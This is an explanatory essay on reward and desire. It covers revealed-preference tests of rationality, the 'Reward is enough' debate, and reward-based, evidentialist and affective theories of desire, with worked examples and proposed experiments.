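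Economists have tested whether people's choices fit any stable utility function, without specifying which one. The method rests on a theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967. A utility function that gave every basket of goods the same score would fit any purchases, so the test assumes that people prefer more to less. Under that assumption, people fail the test if their choices contradict one another.

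For example, a shopper with £10 buys 2 apples and 4 loaves when apples cost £1 and loaves £2. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 apples and 2 loaves, again for £10. Each week she could have bought the other week's basket for £8, so her first choice implies that she prefers the first basket, and her second choice implies the opposite. A common score for consistency is the largest share of her budget at which the contradiction disappears, which here is 0.8. Someone with no contradictions scores 1.

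In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman gave such a test to 1,182 Dutch adults. In each of 25 rounds, people divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one, picked at random, would pay out. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from round to round. The average score was 0.88, meaning that budgets would have had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove the contradictions. Most people were far more consistent than simulated people who chose at random, whose average score was about 0.66. People with scores one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, which suggests that the score reflects something that matters outside the experiment but does not show that consistency made them richer.

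A high score is still weak evidence of maximising. Someone who put everything in the first account whatever the exchange rate would score 1, even though the other account was equally likely to pay and often offered more. Someone who always took the same amount from each account would also score 1, without calculating any utilities. The 25 rounds also took place in one sitting, so they can't show that preferences stay stable for years.

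### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and two colleagues, then at the AI company DeepMind, accept that one can always choose a reward to fit a behaviour. They make the bolder claim that abilities such as perception, language and social skill arise because they help an animal, person or machine to maximise some simpler reward. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the place. The researchers suggest that evolution shaped the human newborn's brain and that learning to maximise an intrinsic reward turns it into an adult brain.

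They also argue that many different rewards would produce much the same abilities. Even a reward of 1 for each round pebble collected might lead someone to study the tides, persuade others to help and found a company. If so, people's abilities are poor evidence of which reward they pursue, or whether they pursue only one. Language, for example, could have come from several rewards even if a single reward would have been enough to produce it.

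TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, and criticises its defenders for repeating it instead of offering specific evidence. The squirrel example makes a definite claim about hunger, but it would be hard to say what human behaviour could refute the general hypothesis.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that animals and people have several objectives that no single number can replace. One of their reasons is that one signal could not combine pain, which needs an immediate response, with hunger, which can wait for hours or days. That argument is weak, because a single total could give present pain more weight.

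Their point about trade-offs is better. Suppose one job scores 10 for interest and 0 for free time, another scores 0 and 10, and a balanced job scores 4 on both. With any weights that add up to 1, at least one of the extreme jobs scores 5 or more, while the balanced job scores 4. So no such weighted sum can explain why someone takes the balanced job. But a single number can explain it if each job is rated by the lower of its two scores. The example therefore counts against adding up objectives with fixed weights, but not against all single rewards.

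Vamplew and colleagues argue that a learner with a separate record for each objective can adjust almost at once when its needs change, as the rats in the salt experiment did.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that researchers should stop taking the reward hypothesis for granted. They don't reject it, but they want researchers to notice what each axiom excludes. Completeness is the most doubtful axiom for people, who may find some values impossible to compare. Having no preference because two options can't be compared is different from being indifferent. If a student were exactly indifferent between becoming a lawyer and a clarinettist, an extra £100 a year for lawyers should settle the matter. If it doesn't, she has no ranking of the two careers. She will still have to choose, and if she chooses law, someone can assign it the higher reward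 afterwards, but that number would only record her decision, as R recorded the porridge, and could not have helped her make it.

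## Theories of desire built on reward

A reward could help the student choose between law and the clarinet only if it was operating in her before she chose. Several philosophers and psychologists think something like this exists, and they explain desire by how the brain learns from reward. They disagree about whether a desire is a link to the reward signal, an estimate of value or an expected feeling.

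### What makes something a desire

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder set out one such theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and developed it with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). People who want something usually try to get it, enjoy getting it and learn from getting it. Schroeder argues that only the link to learning makes wanting a desire, while effort and enjoyment are its usual effects. In his theory, wanting something for its own sake consists of the brain treating it as a reward, so that the thought that it has happened helps produce the signal that drives reward learning.

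Suppose a father wants his daughter to pass her driving test. When she tells him she has passed, the thought that she has passed feeds into his reward signal. On this theory, his desire is the link between that thought and the signal, but what he wants is for her to pass. He may never have heard of reward signals, and the theory gives him no reason to swap her success for an electrode that produces the same signal.

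The theory's main attraction is that it covers desires that lead to no action or pleasure. A woman may want a jury to reach the right verdict without any influence from her, and a severely depressed man may want his children to do well although nothing pleases him. The theory also explains why some behaviour doesn't seem to involve desire. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, though he doesn't care about hearing anything. Schroeder and Arpaly can say that he doesn't want the radios on, because his brain doesn't treat their being on as a reward.

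Quinn's example is harder for reward theorists to handle if each radio also sets off a reward signal. Their theory then implies that the man wants the radios on for their own sake, even though he still sees no point in it. They could accept this, since people do have desires they find pointless.

Prediction errors cause a more practical difficulty when the father is already certain that his daughter will pass. The news that she passed then produces no error, even though he wanted her to pass. But if passing has a reward of 1, failure would have produced an error of −1 instead of 0. Her success therefore still contributes 1 to the calculation, and a defender of the theory can tie the father's desire to the reward, r, instead of to the burst of dopamine.

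The theory also distinguishes wanting something for its own sake from wanting it as a means to something else. A tone that predicts juice produces a dopamine burst because it raises the monkey's expectations, not because the tone is itself a reward. But the burst looks the same in a recording either way, so researchers need another way to identify the reward, r, before they can use the theory to find out what anyone wants. They also have to account for evidence from rats that dopamine helps them learn links between neutral sounds, since a rat presumably does not want every sound it learns about.

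### Values that steer behaviour

In *The Evaluative Mind*, Haas (2023) makes the more general claim that the mind evaluates things as better or worse in addition to representing how they are. She assumes that the brain assigns rewards to sensations without the person's awareness, but takes no position on how.

In Haas's theory, the function of valuing is to guide selection. Someone looking for a café can't study every object in the street, so her brain has to select where she looks. Haas cites evidence that reward guides eye movements and guides attention more precisely than an object's position or how much it stands out. She also suggests that people with major depression may respond less to rewards and learn less from them, which would explain why they can know all the relevant facts and still struggle to act.

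This evidence makes it hard to treat value as a minor addition to a mind that mostly thinks and perceives. It doesn't show that all selection depends on value, because habits and action prediction errors can favour one action over another whether or not the action is rewarded. Haas notes that supporters of reinforcement learning say it makes real predictions, whereas theories of the predictive brain often explain only findings that researchers already had. This contrast is overstated for active inference, which predicted that students would prefer the more varied snack lotteries.

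Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, defends a more specific view called valuationism. De Font-Reaulx summarises it as the claim that minds contain simple representations of expected value, which steer behaviour and don't require concepts. For example, a toddler can be drawn to a biscuit without being able to think "that biscuit would be good". Sripada applies the same model to moral choices, attention and deliberation.

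Sripada argues in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* that a reinforcement learner can't learn its most basic aims. Suppose a creature's reward is 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. It may take grapes by accident or because it is misinformed, but otherwise it will always take cheese. It can't learn from reward to prefer grapes either, because the reward determines whether it has learned successfully. Adding a second reward to select the first wouldn't solve this, because the second would then be fixed.

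Such a fixed reward seems too crude to explain human interests, because nobody is born wanting the Detroit Lions to win at American football. Sripada answers that the fixed part is an "attachment basis", the set of things people innately respond to, such as companionship and displays of athletic skill. A boy who watches the Lions with his father and friends becomes attached to the team, and its victories then produce reward signals themselves.

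The attachment basis explains how simple beginnings could lead to complicated interests, but a theorist could make it fit any interest by adding to its list of innate responses. To avoid this, researchers would have to settle the list first and then use it to predict attachments. For example, children who watch a sport with people they love should become more attached to a team than children who watch the same matches alone.

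Sripada also has to defend the role of value in choice. His 2026 paper, *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making and Intersystem Competition*, addresses the criticisms that some routes to action bypass value, that different systems in the brain don't share a scale, and that people's preferences shift with context. He distinguishes a scale used in choosing from one used in learning, and a scale for comparing options from one for settling which system takes control. Evidence against one of these scales therefore need not count against the others. Collins's results, for instance, are evidence against slowly learned values in one task, but people might still compare options by value when they choose.

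### The puzzle of reward

De Font-Reaulx thinks that reward-based theories of desire face a puzzle, because they treat reward as both what people learn from and what they ultimately pursue. For people to learn from it, reward has to be simple enough for the brain to produce from birth. But it also has to be rich enough to cover aims such as justice or a child's happiness.

#### Innate rewards

One solution is to treat reward as an innate signal that the brain produces in response to things like high-calorie food, sex and injury. Everything else, such as a $20 note, gets its value by predicting one of these. This fits the learning rules well, but de Font-Reaulx objects that it makes science and love mere means of getting more innate signals.

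A defender of these theories could add company and curiosity to the list of innate rewards, and there is evidence that people have drives for both. A woman who enjoys her friend's company would then not be indirectly seeking food. But if she is seeking the reward signal itself, she still values her friend only as a source of it and should accept any replacement that produces more.

De Font-Reaulx's other objection is that if people pursue the signal itself, the best possible life would be one spent pressing a button that produces it, which philosophers call wireheading. People tend to see similar behaviour, such as compulsively scrolling through bad news, as a problem, and can sometimes resist it when they reflect. The objection counts against the idea that people pursue the signal, but not against innate signals that only drive learning.

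#### Acquired goals

Another solution is to say that people's rewards come from achieving the goals they have adopted. One of de Font-Reaulx's examples is proving the Goldbach conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. This view allows for rich aims, but it must still explain how people acquire their first goals.

De Font-Reaulx also objects that a goal of this kind works very differently from a simple reward. Sugar can teach an infant who has no idea what sugar is, but a mathematician has to understand a proof and judge it correct before being rewarded by it, which may take months. Experiments in which people learned from arbitrary goal images weaken this objection, because they show that an adopted goal can provide quick feedback. But people learned less well when success was harder to recognise, and a valid proof is much harder to recognise than an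 image.

### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx's own solution, evidentialism, separates the two jobs. From birth, the brain produces simple reward signals, which are evidence about a further quantity he calls basic value. People pursue basic value but can only estimate it. *The Pursuit of Value* compares this to judging weight. Someone who lifts a suitcase judges how heavy it is but doesn't decide it, and de Font-Reaulx thinks people's minds likewise represent value as something they can be wrong about.

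The Rescorla-Wagner rule stays almost the same, except that the signal replaces the reward and V estimates basic value. The full version also includes future value, as temporal-difference learning does. Individual signals can be wrong as long as they are right on average. For example, if a bowl of soup has a basic value of 1, three bowls might produce signals of 0.8, 1.3 and 0.9, which average 1. De Font-Reaulx shows that standard temporal-difference learning still arrives at the right values under this condition.

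*We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* proposes something similar, with the example of a person who tries escamoles, an insect dish, for the first time. They enjoy the taste and conclude from this that escamoles are good, much as they would change a belief in response to any other evidence.

#### The sweetener test

De Font-Reaulx acknowledges that learning goes wrong when the signal is systematically misleading, as when someone's target is healthy eating but her signal responds to sugar. An artificial sweetener makes a useful test. Suppose a hiker wants her drinks to give her energy, and a new drink contains only sweetener. Its basic value to her is 0, but each sip produces a signal of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, her estimate develops as follows:

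| How she treats the signal | After 20 drinks | After reading the label | After 20 more drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the thing she pursues | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| As evidence, ignoring the label | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| As evidence, using the label | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows contain the same numbers, but the correct value differs. It is 1 if she pursues the signal, so her estimate is getting closer to it, and 0 if she pursues energy, so her estimate gets further from it with every drink. In the third row, she realises that the sweetener would have produced the signal anyway, so she learns nothing about energy from the taste.

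De Font-Reaulx says that people can discount a misleading reward signal once they know its source, as they can discount an optical illusion. He also gives the example of someone who wants a doughnut but wants it less after reading that it contains 600 calories. A learner who only stored past rewards would have to eat the doughnut and suffer the consequences before wanting it less.

However, many people happily drink diet cola knowing what is in it. An evidentialist can say that they value the taste itself, or that the sweetness still appeals to them after they correct their judgement, just as a visual illusion persists after someone measures the lines. Either explanation may be true, but together they would fit almost any reaction to the label. Researchers could narrow the options by asking people beforehand what they want from the drink. The hiker should lose interest when she reads the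 label, while someone who just wants a sweet drink should not.

The theory's greatest difficulty is saying what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in the mind, as a quantity that affects motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines a man called Kurt who pursues holiness, and argues that we can explain Kurt's behaviour even if nothing in the world is holy. This is a reasonable explanation of behaviour, but it makes error harder to understand. If there is no fact about what is holy, Kurt's signals can't be right or wrong on average, so the proof that he will learn the correct values doesn't apply to him. Lorell, who also treats reward as evidence, likewise asks what, if anything, people's "real values" correspond to in the world.

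Evidentialism may also leave more fixed than it seems to. De Font-Reaulx says that basic value never changes, only people's estimates of it. A person's views about what is good can therefore change a great deal, but something must still determine which signals count as evidence and how strongly. If evolution settled that, a version of Sripada's argument about fixed aims still applies. Even if a person learned that sweetness is a poor guide to energy, she could not learn from reward signals alone that all such signals are poor guides to value.

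### Whether people come to pursue the signal

Turner reaches a similar conclusion in *Reward is not the optimization target* without positing a hidden quantity. Reward strengthens thoughts that are mostly about things other than reward, as in his pizza example.

Turner argues that reward learning favours pursuing anything that always goes with reward as much as it favours pursuing reward itself. Turner offers this as an answer to the objection that reward learning should eventually produce people who pursue reward, because it favours whoever gets the most. If a learner is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, learning favours reaching red objects just as much as getting reward. The learner's success therefore doesn't show which of these it cares about.

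Mathematical proofs also show that some reinforcement learners eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward. If these proofs applied to people, Turner says, the learning process could force someone to cross the world for a highly rewarding drug. But the proofs assume that the learner explores enough to find out how rewarding each option is, and people don't try every drug.

Turner argues that by the time most people could choose direct stimulation, they have come to care about other things, so they don't seek it. A woman who loves her dog can foresee that she would neglect it if she spent her days pressing a button. She refuses for the dog's sake, even if she correctly predicts that the button would be more rewarding.

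#### Planners who model reward

Turner's argument is about learners that don't plan, so a critic can reply that a person who understands what causes her reward signals can plan to get more of them.

Whether a person chooses the plan with the largest expected reward signal depends on how she scores her plans. Suppose she expects a reward signal of 5 from an evening with her dog and 10 from an evening with a brain stimulator. If she scores each plan by its expected signal, she chooses the stimulator. But she might instead score plans by features she has learned to value through past rewards, such as a contented dog. The evening with the dog could then score 5 and the stimulator 0, even though she still expects the same signals.

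*Reward Function Design*, a guide to designing rewards for AI, supports this distinction, explaining that in one common type of artificial learner, complex plans generally depend on a learned estimate of value, not on the true reward function. So the ability to plan makes pursuing the reward signal possible but not inevitable. The divided answers to the experience machine suggest that people may score such plans differently, or that one person may score them in more than one way.

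Turner and de Font-Reaulx both expect the woman to refuse the stimulator, but they disagree about what would happen if she tried it. On Turner's account, the first press would strengthen her tendency to press again, whatever she knew about the cause. On de Font-Reaulx's, a rational evidentialist would recognise the signal as false evidence and learn nothing from it. The woman with the electrode in her thalamus knew what was causing her sensations and wanted help to stop, but kept using the device. Her case fits Turner's account better, though de Font-Reaulx could say that she was not behaving as a rational evidentialist would.

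### Anticipated feeling

The theories so far explain desire through signals and estimates that a person may not be aware of. In *The affective gradient hypothesis*, the Berkeley psychologist Shenhav argues instead that feeling is the only kind of value that drives motivated behaviour. He uses "feeling", or affect, to mean any sense of how good or bad something is, even if it is nearly neutral or lasts only a moment. He excludes habits that run without any value from this claim.

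On his theory, every situation a person can think of comes with a feeling. The feeling has more influence when the situation seems vivid, likely or near. The person's available actions make each situation more or less likely, and she is drawn towards actions that lead to better feelings and away from those that lead to worse ones. As a simple illustration, let the pull of each situation on an action be:

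pull = vividness × feeling × change in probability

Suppose a researcher is writing a grant application. Missing the deadline would feel terrible (−8), its vividness is 0.5, and continuing to write lowers its probability by 0.3. The pull towards writing is 0.5 × −8 × −0.3 = 1.2. Good news by email would feel pleasant (3), its vividness is 0.2, and checking her inbox raises the chance of reading some by 0.5. The pull towards the inbox is 0.2 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is weaker, so she keeps writing.

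Then her phone buzzes. The vividness of good news jumps to 0.9 and the pull towards the inbox rises to 1.35, so she checks her email. An observer would say her goal had changed. Shenhav thinks the brain doesn't need to select a goal, because what we call a goal is a pattern in the feelings guiding someone at the time.

Shenhav came to this view because of a gap in theories of self-control. These theories can explain how someone concentrates on a task, but they usually treat the task as already chosen. In real life, she could instead eat, answer the phone or go to the gym. Shenhav calls this gap the "homungoalus" problem, after the homunculus, an imaginary little person in the head who makes the decisions that a theory fails to explain.

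#### The argument about an arbiter

*The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (Hadi, 2026) reports a talk in which Shenhav used the same problem to argue for a single objective. If one part of the brain maximised reward, another information and a third control over the environment, something would have to decide between them when they conflicted, and the standard it used would be the real objective. Shenhav makes the same argument against dividing the mind into a "hot" emotional system and a "cold" rational one.

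The argument works against theories that list several objectives without explaining how they lead to one action. But competing influences can produce a single outcome without anything comparing them, as when two people pull a rope in opposite directions and it moves towards the stronger one. Juechems and Summerfield's proposal that the greatest need wins could work similarly, provided all the needs act on the same choice.

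Shenhav relies on this possibility himself when he says in his paper that feelings about different outcomes can influence actions directly and in parallel, so the brain may not have to convert them to a common scale. The objective he describes there has many parts, whereas in the talk he emphasised a single code for value. If a fear of missing a deadline can compete with hunger without an arbiter, a feeling could presumably compete with a "cold" judgement in the same way. The argument therefore supports a shared pathway to action more than the claim that everything on that pathway is a feeling.

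#### Evidence on expected feelings

One of Shenhav's students asked people to list their goals for the coming day, then rate how they would feel about the outcomes of pursuing and not pursuing each goal. The bad feelings people expected from not pursuing a goal were a better predictor of what they did than the good feelings they expected from pursuing it. This fits Shenhav's theory, and a study that asked only what people hoped to enjoy could easily miss it. But people who think a goal is important for some other reason would also expect to feel bad about neglecting it.

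Shenhav also describes "affective cliffs", options that would feel so bad that people don't normally consider them. Someone listening to a lecture doesn't keep deciding to stay, but if she thinks of walking out, the idea immediately feels terrible. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz argues on other grounds that a person's values can't lie entirely in the rewards and values she assigns to things. Part of what she cares about may show in which possibilities she distinguishes or considers.

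The surveys in which people chose a job they expected to make them less happy look like direct evidence against Shenhav's theory. He could answer that a rating of overall happiness leaves out particular feelings, such as the dread of turning down money or disappointing a parent. He suggests that addicts may act to avoid the frustration of an unsatisfied craving, which would explain why they pursue a drug they no longer enjoy. These explanations are plausible, but researchers need to measure the feelings before the choice, or the theory will fit any choice people make.

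At the talk, the philosopher Rosa Cao asked whether a supporter of reinforcement learning could simply say that people maximise affect. Shenhav agreed that in one sense they could, but he sees a difference in how the brain does it, because people respond to the few outcomes they have in mind and don't need a value for every possible action. This makes people different from learners that store such values, but much less different from a reinforcement learner that plans a few steps ahead.

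### Observations that would separate the theories

Ordinary choices rarely distinguish these theories. A father who wants his daughter to pass her test will expect to feel good if she does, will probably learn from the news, and will judge it to be a good outcome. Researchers would have to change one of these while leaving the others alone. The theories then make different predictions about whether he still wants her to pass:

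| Change | Schroeder and Arpaly | De Font-Reaulx | Shenhav |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thought of her passing permanently loses its link to the reward signal | No | Yes, until new evidence lowers his estimate | Yes, if he still expects to feel good about it |
| He learns that his past reward signals about it had a misleading cause | Yes, if the link remains | Less than before | Yes, unless this changes how he expects to feel |
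| He can no longer anticipate any feeling about it | Yes, if the link remains | Yes, if he still judges it valuable | No |

Haas's general claim is compatible with all three columns. Sripada's valuationism is closest to de Font-Reaulx's predictions in the first and third rows, because a stored value could keep influencing behaviour without a new signal or a feeling.

Some patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex nearly match the third row. The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues found that such patients could reason well about everyday problems but made disastrous decisions in their own lives. In a gambling task, they also lacked the slight sweating that other people showed before a risky choice. This fits Shenhav's theory, but the same region helps represent the value of options, so the damage may have impaired both valuation and feeling.

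A more precise experiment could test whether knowing the source of a reward signal changes how much people learn from it. Researchers could give hungry volunteers two equally sweet drinks, one with sugar and one with sweetener, each after a different unfamiliar picture. Half the volunteers would be told which drink was which. Before anyone's body had time to respond to the sugar, the researchers would measure how much people had come to like each picture. If people learn from the signal regardless of what they know, as Turner's account implies, liking for both pictures should rise about equally in both groups. If people treat the signal as evidence about energy, liking for the picture paired with sweetener should rise less in the informed group.

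The volunteers would also have to rate how they expected each drink to make them feel. If the informed group expected less pleasure from the sweetener, Shenhav's theory would predict the same result as de Font-Reaulx's. The two theories would predict different results only for people who expected to enjoy both drinks equally but believed that just one would do them any good.
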